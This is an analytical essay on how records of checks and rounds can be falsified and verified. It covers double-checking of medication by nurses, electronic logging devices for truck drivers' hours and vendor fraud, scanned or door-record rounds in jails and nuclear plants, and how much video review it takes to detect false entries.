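The apparent decline among the less experienced nurses could be chance, but double-checking clearly didn't help them. Two nurses who each missed errors independently at the single-check rate would together have found about 89% of the errors. Part of the shortfall was due to social loafing, where people try less hard because someone else is also doing the job. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair. Double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

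An error can reach the patient even when two nurses check the step that contains it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses reached the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses had gone over the step that was wrong.

### The case for fewer and better checks

ISMP answered the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It pointed out that few of the studies had tested what it recommends, a truly independent check for a small number of dangerous medicines. It also said that all seven studies comparing two nurses with one had found fewer errors with two. That reading is generous, because one of the seven recorded four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking,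 a difference that could easily be chance.

ISMP would keep the double-check for medicines such as intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy, but opposes requiring it for every medicine given to a child, as the Sydney hospital nearly did. It says independent checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. But the 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work, where the checker usually works at a bench rather than moving between patients. ISMP's table shows much lower figures for nurses in some simulations. In one, a second nurse found only 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist, and 80% with a checklist that specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity.

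The strongest argument for selective checking is that it saves nursing time. If the Sydney hospital kept only a tenth of its compulsory checks and allowed twice as long for each, they would take about 27 nurse-hours a day instead of 133. A nurse who does three checks in a shift can also treat them more seriously than one who does thirty. One finding favours checking everything. In *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with those that double-checked everything. However, the errors were self-reported, and units with no double-check at all did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. Units that had noticed more errors may also have introduced selective checks in response.

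On balance, ISMP is right about which checks to keep, but asking nurses to check independently isn't enough, since Sydney's policy already called for that. ISMP Canada wanted nurses to document their separate calculations, which would at least leave two numbers to compare. Software could also hide the first nurse's number until the second has entered one. The 2026 trial also suggests choosing an experienced nurse as the checker, which is difficult on a short-staffed ward.

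Barcode scanning at the bedside can replace part of the check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the software warns of any mismatch with the order. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (2023) cites reductions of up to 54% in administration errors. According to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025), four systematic reviews suggest that scanning reduces errors of medicine, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors, and results vary considerably between studies. Nurses also find ways around the scanners. ISMP prefers scanning for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and would use the second nurse to check for wrong pump settings and mixed-up lines. The fluorouracil case supports that division, because a scanner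 would probably have accepted the bag, which held the right drug in the right amount for the right patient.

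## Electronic logging devices in trucks

A long-haul truck driver usually works alone and far from the employer, so no colleague can vouch for when they drove or slept. Since December 2017, the United States has required most of these drivers to use an electronic logging device (ELD), a unit wired to the truck's engine that records driving time automatically. Roadside inspectors use the record to enforce the hours-of-service rules, which broadly limit a driver to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day and then require 10 hours off.

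### What paper logs let drivers do

For decades, drivers recorded their hours in a paper logbook. Each page had a 24-hour grid, and the driver drew a line across it to show when they were driving, doing other work, resting in the berth behind the seats, or off duty. Drivers could falsify the log by recording 11 hours of driving when they had driven 14, or a start time of ten when they had started at six. Some kept a second logbook to show to inspectors. Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that people in the business often called the logs "comic books".

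An inspector could catch a false log page only by finding something that contradicted it, such as a toll receipt from a road the truck had supposedly not reached. The employer could check more easily but didn't always want to, because a false log could benefit the company as well as the driver. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains that many drivers are paid by the mile, so they could earn more by driving longer, and that some said they had to break the limits to keep to their dispatchers' schedules.

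### What the device records and what the driver still enters

Congress ordered the switch to electronic logs in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration published the detailed rule in 2015. The device uses engine data to record whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving and how far it has gone. It also records the time and the truck's position. Once the truck moves, the log automatically switches to "driving". If the truck then stands still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm or change the entry. If the driver does not respond within a minute, the device changes the entry to "on duty, not driving".

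The log is independent evidence of driving, but drivers still self-attest to the rest of their day. When the engine is off, the device can't detect whether the driver is asleep or unloading pallets, so the driver chooses the entry. A driver who spends two hours unloading can log them as rest and appear to have taken the full 10 hours off.

The regulator, FMCSA (2015), accepted in its rule that carriers would still need other documents to verify this part of the day. A carrier is a trucking company, which may be one person with one truck. It must keep up to eight documents for every 24 hours a driver is on duty, such as delivery papers, dispatch records, expense receipts and payroll records. Ideally, each document identifies the driver and gives a date, place and time. A warehouse receipt stamped at 3 p.m. can expose a driver who claims to have been asleep then, if someone compares the receipt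 with the claim.

The device also doesn't verify who is driving. Drivers log in under their own names, and two drivers who share a truck can legally take turns at the wheel. A driver working alone can invent a partner and log in as that person after running out of hours. The log then records the truck's movements accurately to the minute but divides them between a real driver and one who doesn't exist. The watchman's clock had the same weakness, since it recorded when someone turned a key but not who turned it.

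Drivers make mistakes with the device, such as forgetting to log off duty before going to bed, so they and their carriers can make limited edits. Each edit must include an explanation, and the driver must approve any change the carrier proposes. The original entry stays in the record, and nobody may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically. FMCSA presented these rules partly as protection for drivers, because a carrier that wants more driving time might otherwise alter the log itself.

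Several groups are exempt. Short-haul drivers who qualify to use timecards don't need a detailed log. Others may keep paper logs if they need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30, if the vehicle they are driving is itself being delivered, or if it predates model year 2000. The last exemption lets anyone willing to run an old truck avoid the rule. The government still supports it, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) lists it among things done for drivers.

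### The forecast and the evidence behind it

FMCSA forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The forecast depended on better records making drivers obey the limits, which would leave them less tired and so less likely to crash.

FMCSA's economic case for the rule depended more on paperwork savings than on preventing crashes. Using a 7% discount rate, the agency estimated that the rule would cost $1,836 million a year, bring safety benefits of $572 million, and save $2,438 million on paperwork. The paperwork savings alone exceeded the cost, so ELDs could be worth having even if they did not make roads safer, though supporters did not usually argue for them on that basis.

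FMCSA also had a 2014 study, done for it by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, that used records from 11 carriers to compare trucks with and without electronic recorders. Trucks with recorders had an 11.7% lower crash rate and a 5.1% lower rate of preventable crashes, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Their violations of the driving limits were 53% lower. FMCSA called this "a clear safety benefit" but acknowledged that the sample leaned towards larger fleets.

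The details support that conclusion less well. The researchers found no significant difference in fatigue-related crashes, which hours limits exist to prevent, and attributed this to having too few such crashes to analyze. Also, if preventable crashes were only 5.1% lower while all crashes were 11.7% lower, then the crashes that drivers could not have prevented must have been more than 11.7% lower. A device that keeps drivers rested should reduce preventable crashes more than unpreventable ones. One likely explanation is that the two groups of trucks differed in other ways, such as their routes or age, and that some of the apparent benefit came from those differences.

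### What happened when the rule took effect

Supply chain and economics researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the mandate's effects. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they analyzed four million roadside inspections and every crash that met the federal reporting threshold between January 2017 and September 2018. That period includes almost a year before the mandate, light enforcement from December 18, 2017, and strict enforcement from April 1, 2018.

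A simple comparison of before and after would mix up the mandate with everything else that changed in 2018, such as the weather and the amount of freight. Many of the largest carriers, however, had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group and estimated the effect on small carriers with a method called difference-in-differences:

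effect = (small carriers after − small carriers before) − (large carriers after − large carriers before)

The second bracket estimates how the small carriers would have changed anyway. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the mandate.

MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* gives researchers' early figures by carrier size. The crash and unsafe-driving figures compare roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017.

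| | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections finding an intentional hours violation | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Fell | Almost no change |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Up by roughly as much | Slightly down, could be chance |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |

Intentional violations include false logs, missing logs and driving past the daily limit. The rate of these violations among one-truck carriers fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and to 6.0% under strict enforcement, then leveled off. The researchers suggest that some drivers still thought cheating was worth the risk because inspections are infrequent.

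Unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, rose 43.4% among one-truck carriers, from 248 a week to 356. They rose 6.5% among large carriers, a gap of about 37 percentage points. The final paper reported a smaller increase of 26%, presumably because it adjusted for more of the other differences.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) concluded that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to large firms' and may have risen. The evidence of a rise is considerably weaker than the evidence that they did not fall. The University of Arkansas put the weaker finding in the headline of its article, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, in which Balthrop says the extra speeding "likely" caused more accidents.

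The share of driver inspections with at least one hours violation also fell in FMCSA's own count, from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. These rates are far below the researchers' 10.6%, probably because the agency was counting a narrower set of violations across carriers of every size.

All these figures come from inspectors reading logs, and the mandate changed the logs. A paper log could hide a violation that an ELD would reveal, so the real improvement may have been larger than the measured one. A falsified electronic log looks like compliance, so it inflates the measured improvement. The Congressional Research Service points out that the mandate left the hours limits unchanged and only made them harder to evade, so carriers who protested afterward that they could no longer do their work had probably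 been exceeding the limits before.

### Why drivers might speed up

The researchers explain the rise in unsafe driving as offense displacement, criminologists' term for switching to a different offense when someone starts monitoring the first. An ELD enforces the limits on hours but doesn't prevent speeding, and drivers paid by the mile have good reason to speed so they can cover more miles within those limits.

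Suppose a driver reaches a warehouse at six in the morning, just after starting work, and waits four hours for a load that has to travel 600 miles. The driver's 14-hour day began at six, so the truck must be parked by eight in the evening. That leaves ten hours, or nine and a half after a half-hour break, so the driver has to average 63 miles per hour, including time spent in towns and traffic.

With a paper log, the driver could have falsely recorded a 10 a.m. start and arrived at, say, 9 p.m. without hurrying. An ELD has already recorded the morning drive to the warehouse, so the driver must either deliver late or drive faster. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that drivers seemed to be "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window".

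Waiting of this kind is common, and drivers usually aren't paid for it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that it costs each driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year. Waiting is harder on small carriers. A large carrier can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver drops an empty trailer, picks up a full one and leaves. If a small carrier can't afford spare trailers, its driver has to wait while the customer loads the truck. This would explain why unsafe driving increased most among the smallest firms, and it led the researchers to propose more flexible hours rules.

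### Objections to the crash findings

One objection is that the researchers counted the wrong crashes, since hours limits are supposed to prevent fatigue and most truck crashes have other causes. By one estimate, up to 20% of large truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver. If ELDs prevented a tenth of those, total crashes would fall by at most 2%, which would be easy to miss when weekly crash counts at small carriers had changed by more than 11%. FMCSA's forecast of 1,844 prevented crashes was less than 2% of the crashes in its national database, so a benefit of that size may have occurred somewhere in the industry without being detectable in the study.

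Nobody can count fatigue crashes reliably. There is no equivalent of a blood-alcohol test for tiredness, and the Congressional Research Service says investigators hesitate to list fatigue as a factor because they may have to defend the finding in court. Total crashes are also the better measure of whether the roads became safer, because they include any crashes that hurried drivers caused, which a count of fatigue crashes would miss.

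Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. He told CCJ, another trade magazine, that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after April 1, 2018 than in the eight months before. He credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their ELDs. These systems let a manager in the office see how fast each truck is going.

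Both findings could be true. Bryan's total covers the whole industry, whereas the increase that Scott and colleagues found was concentrated among the smallest carriers, and an owner who drives the company's only truck has no manager watching. Bryan's comparison is the weaker test of the mandate. His "before" period includes more than three months in which drivers already had to use ELDs. The seasons also differ, since the "before" period runs from August to March and the "after" period from April to November. Scott and colleagues compared the same months in both years and had a control group. Still, Bryan's explanation suggests that ELDs don't have to lead to more speeding if someone also monitors speed.

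Another weakness of the study is that 2018 was an unusually good year for trucking, with high prices for urgent loads. The researchers adjusted for the volume of freight and used registration data to account for new carriers. But high prices also give drivers a reason to hurry, and this probably affected owner-operators, who often take loads at the going rate, more than employees of large fleets with long contracts. The boom may therefore have caused some of the extra speeding. It is unlikely to explain the fall in hours violations, since a driver chasing high prices would want to work longer.

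The owner-operators' association had challenged an earlier version of the rule in court. Its research foundation agreed with the study that ELDs had not improved safety, but warned in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* that safety campaigners might use the speeding results to argue for devices that limit a truck's speed.

### How falsification moved to the vendor

Under the ELD rule, a driver can't simply write down a false driving time, but someone who controls the software can still falsify the record. Most carriers buy the device as a service from a vendor that stores the logs and provides support. The rule forbids the vendor to alter original records, but the vendor writes the code that is supposed to prevent such changes.

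To sell a device, the manufacturer certifies to FMCSA that it meets the technical requirements, and FMCSA adds it to a public list. For most of the system's history, FMCSA relied on the manufacturer's word. The rule was meant to end self-attestation by drivers, but it introduced self-attestation by manufacturers, who are paid by the carriers whose hours their devices record.

In December 2025, FMCSA began vetting applications more strictly before listing a device. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) said that "bad actors" had been using fraudulent ELDs to break the hours rules. FMCSA kept self-certification, however, and had to deal separately with the devices already on the list.

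The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 electronic logging devices from its certified device list on November 12, 2026, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and their providers withdrew the other 12. According to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026), the agency alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to have driving time erased and replaced with false rest periods while the truck was still on the road. It also alleged that some providers uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections, and that others produced logs showing trucks traveling at up to 130 miles per hour.

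The last allegation shows how such fraud works and how an inspector might catch it. A truck takes 10 hours to cover 650 miles at 65 miles per hour. A vendor can delete half of those hours, but the pickup in one city and the delivery in another are much harder to change. The log then implies an average speed of 130 miles per hour, and a computer could search every log for impossible speeds like this. A more careful vendor would delete only an hour and a half, so the speed would be about 76 miles per hour, which doesn't look absurd.

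Carriers that had bought the revoked devices got 60 days to replace them, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). After that, an inspector can order their drivers off the road. Many of these carriers may have bought the devices in good faith, since the devices were on a government list.

Removing a brand doesn't necessarily remove the product. In *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, Wilkens (2026) writes that many devices sold under different names run on the same software. Wilkens is director of cybersecurity at a freight industry association whose researchers investigated the software. FMCSA revoked at least 79 devices between the start of 2025 and June 2026, but other devices running the same software as a revoked one could remain on the list with the same faults. The November removal was larger, but it would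 have the same problem if FMCSA chose the devices brand by brand.

Since April 1, 2026, inspectors have ordered drivers to stop work when tampering with the ELD produces a false log, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). They issued 146 of these out-of-service orders during a three-day inspection campaign in May, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

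The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and enforcement officials, then used crash and inspection records from the previous two years to compare carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering during the May drive with carriers they hadn't. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the estimated crash rate was 55.7% higher for the cited carriers. Inspectors had also ordered the cited carriers' drivers and vehicles off the road at higher rates.

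The alliance warns that this is an association. The vehicle figures support this warning, because falsifying a log doesn't wear out a truck's brakes. Carriers that tamper with logs apparently also neglect maintenance, which itself causes crashes. Inspectors may also look harder for tampering at carriers with bad records, which would produce part of the same correlation. Tampering could still be a very useful warning sign, because a regulator deciding which carriers to visit needs to know only that the cited ones crash more.

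### Would independent certification help?

Four days after the November removal, Lockridge reported on a plan from the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the industry's largest trade group, to replace self-certification with independent third-party testing, as in Canada. ATA thinks FMCSA could carry out three of the plan's six recommendations fairly quickly without new regulations. ATA's members include large fleets that have an interest in stricter checks because they lose business to cheaper competitors who cheat.

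An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that using a third party does not guarantee honest results. Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what would happen if factories could no longer choose their auditors.

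The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system, while the other 240 continued as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the auditor's visit, and the auditors knew this might happen. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

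Engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system and found that many of the auditors' reports were false. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't.

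Emissions at factories in the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate reports to the regulator. No one has shown a comparable result for ELDs, where better records improved compliance with the hours limits without a visible fall in crashes. This may be because Gujarat's auditors measured pollution itself, while an ELD measures hours, which are only one influence on safety.

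The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus mattered most. But the old system already had third-party auditors with their own equipment and a legal duty to report accurately. An ELD certifier that depends on device makers for its business will be in a similar position to those auditors. FMCSA could reduce this danger by assigning certifiers to devices and paying them from a fund that all makers pay into.

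Even an honest certifier would miss some of the abuses alleged in November. A laboratory might drive a truck for a week, correctly find that the device recorded every mile, and approve it, but the vendor's support staff could still erase hours for anyone who phoned. A maker could also change its software after the device passed. Certification would do more against devices that never met the technical requirements. If it applied to the underlying software as well as the brand, it would also help with the problem Wilkens describes.

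The relationship between the carrier and the ELD vendor is a closer parallel to Gujarat. The carrier chooses the vendor, pays it and can leave if the records cause trouble, just as a factory could replace an auditor who reported too much smoke. Certification doesn't change that relationship. Assigning vendors to carriers at random would be impractical because a fleet builds much of its daily work around the vendor's software, but FMCSA could easily copy the repeat measurements. Its staff could pose as a small carrier, buy a device, drive a known route and ask the support line to remove two hours from the log. FMCSA could also pick ordinary trips at random and compare the logs with toll and weigh-station records, which neither the carrier nor the vendor controls.

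## Scanned checkpoints for rounds in jails and nuclear plants

A device can detect when a truck is being driven by monitoring its engine, but an officer who walks past a row of jail cells leaves no trace. Some jails therefore mount barcodes along the route, and the officer scans each one with a handheld reader that stores the time and place. Nuclear plants have obtained similar evidence from the card readers on their doors. Both records are good evidence that someone was there, but they can't show whether the officer looked at the prisoners or the operator read the gauges.

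### Written logs of rounds that nobody made

Jail officers make rounds, also called safety checks, to find out whether each prisoner is alive and well. The rules may require a round every 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the jail and the type of housing. Without scanners, the officer typically writes the time on a form, so the record is self-attestation.

At the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, officers in the Special Housing Unit had to make a round every 30 minutes, and two officers had to count the prisoners at set hours and sign a slip. In August 2019 the unit held Jeffrey Epstein, a financier facing sex trafficking charges, who had apparently attempted suicide on July 23. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated his death and reported in 2023, in *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the BOP's Custody, Care, and Supervision* (the BOP is the federal Bureau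 of Prisons), that staff made no rounds after about 10:40 p.m. on August 9 but falsified round sheets and count slips to show that they had. Staff found Epstein hanged in his cell at about 6:30 the next morning.

The outside record in this case was surveillance video. *Correctional Officers Charged With Falsifying Records On August 9th And 10th* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) alleges that the two officers on duty spent much of the night sitting at their desk, browsing the internet and moving around the common area. The video confirmed that nobody entered the area where Epstein had his cell, which was the closest one to the desk. Both officers allegedly signed for counts at midnight, 3 a.m. and 5 a.m., so the second signature provided no independent check. Michigan Public (2019) reported that they allegedly skipped more than 75 checks. They pleaded not guilty,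 and the case was dismissed after they met the terms of agreements with prosecutors.

Investigators were lucky to have any video. Nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording in late July, although they still sent live pictures to the monitoring stations.

In 2024 the inspector general wrote to the Bureau of Prisons about another death, which followed an assault. *DOJ OIG Releases Management Advisory Memorandum of Concerns* reports that two officers had skipped several rounds and falsified the log. Following routine practice, prison staff photocopied that day's log and destroyed the original about 30 days later, which complicated a possible prosecution. The announcement doesn't identify the outside record that contradicted the log. According to Government Executive's *Federal prison employees falsified logs in case where inmate committed suicide* (the headline wrongly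 calls the death a suicide), the memorandum notes that investigations of falsified logs often begin with information from an inquiry into a crime by a prisoner. If so, many false logs probably go unnoticed because nothing else happened that night to prompt an investigation.

Replacing a paper log with an electronic one doesn't help if the officer still writes the entries. In Florida, jail staff must check on children in adult jails at least every 10 minutes. A supervisor at the Seminole County jail saw on video that a deputy had stayed at a table in the juvenile wing for about 40 minutes. Some of the cells were upstairs, but the deputy had made an entry in the electronic logbook for each juvenile. Toohey reports in *Seminole jail deputy fired for skipping mandatory checks on juvenile inmates* that investigators compared video with the log for six hours of each of the deputy's three most recent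 shifts there. They found about 230 false entries, almost 40% of the total. The deputy said the tablet had connection problems, but the video and input records didn't support this.

Besides inventing rounds, officers also cut them short or leave them out of the log. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Los Angeles Police Department Metropolitan Detention Center* (2016) compared paper logs with 264 hours of video from the city police's busiest jail. Of 198 checks, 163 fell short of the law, department policy or the department's stated expectations. About half of the 163 involved supposedly empty cell blocks that officers had neither entered nor logged, so this isn't a falsification rate. Excluding all 85 checks of supposedly empty blocks, 80 of the remaining 113 (71%) fell short, mostly because officers never entered the block.

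The logs' headcounts were generally inaccurate too. Video showed a man wandering for about two hours in a block that the log listed as empty. Detectives had taken him there for an interview, and officers walked past without updating the log. The police were working to replace the paper logs with an electronic system, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016).

### Door records at nuclear plants

Operators at nuclear plants make rounds to inspect equipment and log its condition. On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's computerized door records. The operator had marked several areas "SAT" (satisfactory), but according to the door records he had never entered some of them.

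The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) describes what other plants then found. Random checks at Millstone in Connecticut found that several operators had logged rounds they had not completed, while similar checks at Haddam Neck found nothing. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was already comparing door records with logged rounds at random and caught several operators that way. Across Seabrook, Oyster Creek and Millstone, at least one person lost their job, several resigned and others were suspended.

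The security department kept the door records for its own purposes, and the operators had no part in writing them. To fake a visit, an operator would have had to walk to the room and use the card, and going in to look would then have taken little extra effort. But someone who follows a colleague through an open door may leave no entry, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone.

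A door record also can't confirm what the person did inside. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two technicians tested instruments in the system that shuts down the reactor. They didn't follow the procedure properly and then made up the data on the calibration sheet. Door records could only have shown that they had been in the right room.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its inspectors look for the problem nationwide. In *Verification of Plant Records*, an October 1993 letter to plant owners, it reported that about 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs. The people responsible included contractors working as fire watches, who patrol an area to make up for fire protection that is out of service, so a skipped patrol leaves the area without the substitute protection as well.

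The plants' own inquiries found reasons other than laziness for the false entries. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had made the round. When a shift required more than one round, they tended to do the first carefully and the second much less so. At one plant, operators had to change in and out of protective clothing so often that nobody could reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, so punishing them would not have produced honest logs. The commission issued violation notices without fines because the plants had found the false entries themselves and disciplined the people involved.

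Some plant operators continued to skip rounds. In a blog post about falsified logs, the consultant Paradies (2018) quotes the commission on an investigation it completed in August 2017. At least 13 operators at one plant had skipped rounds over three months while entering data in an electronic log as if they had made them.

### How a scanned round works

Scanning checkpoints during a round produces a record similar to the nuclear plants' door record in buildings where the officer may not open a door at each stop. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department uses this system in its jails. Barcodes hang throughout the housing areas, like the keys for a portable watchman's clock, and the deputy scans each one with a handheld reader while walking the route. According to the department's *Inmate Safety Checks*, the system automatically records the time, date, location, and the deputy's name and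 employee number in an electronic log.

Software can also alert a supervisor when the time since the last scan exceeds the required interval. A paper log can't send an alert, and an officer may fill in the missing times before a supervisor reads it. An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who is free to make the check.

The rules require deputies to do much more than scan a checkpoint, but the scan record doesn't show whether they did the rest. Deputies must look at each prisoner's whole body for signs of life, such as breathing or movement, and for signs of distress. They must remove any sheet or towel that blocks the view, and if they have any doubt about a prisoner's condition, they must try to get a response.

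The record isn't always reliable evidence even of presence. When the scanner is broken or an area has no barcodes, deputies type an entry by hand, which is self-attestation again. A supervisor should therefore look into any deputy whose scanner seems to break unusually often. Printed barcodes are also easy to photograph, so unless the system guards against copies, a deputy could scan pictures of them without leaving the desk, much as the guard with the screwdriver turned all the keys in the security office.

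The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Title 15 Compliance, Inmate Safety Checks Audit* (2019) compared scan records with video at one of the county's jails. Title 15 of California's regulations requires a check at least once an hour. In a random sample from January 2019, 93 of 95 checks on cells met the hourly limit, and 87 met the department's own 30-minute limit. In the dormitories, 48 of 93 checks were on time, 28 were late, and 17 never took place.

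The scan record showed those gaps, but that evidently wasn't enough to get the rounds done. Watch commanders were supposed to make an unannounced visit to each housing area at least once a week on every shift, and the log showed only 110 of the 288 visits. Sergeants did far better, with 1,745 of 1,791 visits logged, but they signed the log themselves, so that figure is self-reported.

The audit also found four cell checks that were missing from the scan record, although the video showed that deputies had made them. A supervisor who treated every missing scan as a missed round would have blamed those deputies unfairly.

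The cell figures don't show that scanning raised compliance from the 18% found at the city police jail to 98%. The county jail's auditors measured whether checks were on time, while the city jail's investigators also required officers to walk through the whole block. The county audit was also the bureau's first of safety checks at that jail, so there was no earlier result to compare it with. It therefore can't show whether scanning reduced missed checks, let alone deaths.

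### Scanning without looking

A later investigation in the same county examined the quality of safety checks, which scans do not record. Henry, in *L.A. County jail deputies’ safety checks decline when supervisors aren’t watching*, describes a 2026 report by the county's inspector general. Investigators watched video of 171 checks over two weeks in October in one dormitory of Men's Central Jail. The checks were on time, but only 2% were of acceptable quality. They lasted 39 seconds on average in a dormitory of 82 people, or about half a second per person.

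On about 93% of these checks, staff didn't enter the bathroom, though the rules required it and a man had suffered fatal injuries in the dormitory's showers two years earlier. The checks also came at predictable times, breaking the department's rule that deputies should vary them so that prisoners can't plan around the next one. A scan record could at least reveal the regular timing.

About 90% of checks in two units of another jail, Twin Towers, passed the same review. But a check on a cell failed only if the deputy plainly looked away or didn't move their head, so a quick glance would pass.

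Deputies at Twin Towers knew how to make a proper check, so lack of training doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the investigators toured the jails with senior managers, deputies there spent several seconds at each cell and shone flashlights to get a response. On video from before and after the visit, they hurried past without slowing down.

Haley Broder, who chairs a commission that inspects the county's jails, reports watching deputies scan barcodes outside cells they couldn't see into because of hanging sheets. The Los Angeles County Chief Executive Office's *Prioritizing Dignity and Life in the Los Angeles County Jails* (2025) includes similar observations from several oversight bodies, but also describes the department's recent effort to improve as strong. The door records at Seabrook had an advantage because operators used the card to get into the room, whereas a deputy scans a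 barcode only to prove that the round took place and can do so without checking the cell.

The inspector general wants more barcodes so that deputies have to complete the whole route. A barcode inside the bathroom would probably get them to go in, but scanning it would still show only that they were there. Each extra barcode also gives a hurried deputy another thing to look at instead of the prisoners.

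The inspector general raised concerns about the timing or quality of checks in about 40% of the 253 deaths in the county's jails from 2020 through 2025. The sheriff's department objects that this doesn't mean the checks caused or contributed to the deaths. That is a fair point, since even a careful round can miss an overdose that happens ten minutes later. But some of the cases are hard to excuse. In July 2024, 20 deputies were reprimanded over 19 hours of poor checks. If they kept to the hourly limit, they made at least 19 rounds in that time, yet they failed to notice a man who had been dead long enough for his body to stiffen.

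### How many entries to compare with video

To find out whether an officer looked, a supervisor has to compare some of the entries with video. This can be slow. The investigators at the city police jail watched long stretches of video from two camera angles, averaging 80 minutes for each check they assessed. A scan's timestamp makes the job much quicker, because the supervisor knows which few minutes to watch.

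Checking a small sample of entries can be enough to detect falsification when most entries are false. In Travis County, Texas, a supervisor reviewing video noticed that an officer didn't seem to be making checks at the times in the logbook. According to FOX 7 Austin's *TCSO*, the officer had not made 34 of the 49 checks logged during one week in June. The officer reportedly told detectives that the false entries went back one to two months.

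Suppose that a share f of the entries is false and the supervisor picks n of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − f of being genuine, so the probability that all n are genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In Travis County, f was 34/49, or about 0.69. With three entries, P = 1 − (15/49)³, or about 97%, and slightly higher if the supervisor never picks the same entry twice. If the officer was already skipping checks at that rate in the first week, three short video clips would almost certainly have exposed the practice then.

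The supervisor must check many more entries when false ones are rarer. For a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry, (1 − f)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f). If 5% of entries are false, this gives 58.4, so the supervisor must check 59 entries.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that three entries expose it | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
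|---|---|---|
| 69% (the Travis County officer) | 97% | 3 |
| 40% (roughly the Seminole County deputy) | 78% | 6 |
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

When f is small, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by f.

These figures depend on which entries the supervisor samples from. Suppose a jail has 20 officers who each log 49 checks a week, and one falsifies 34 while the rest are honest. About 3.5% of the jail's entries are false, and a random sample of 60 from the whole jail has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the supervisor instead picks three entries from each officer, the total is still 60, but the chance of including a false entry rises to 97%.

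The formula also assumes that supervisors recognize a bad check when they see one. In Los Angeles County, sergeants audited checks every day without a common standard, and they approved some in which deputies hadn't walked the required route or looked into every cell. If 5% of entries are bad and a reviewer recognizes only half of those, the number of entries to review for a 95% chance of catching at least one rises from 59 to 119. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Safety Check Audits* (2025) calls for audits on every shift that compare checks against video for quality as well as timing. These audits will achieve little if reviewers count walking past the cells as a check.

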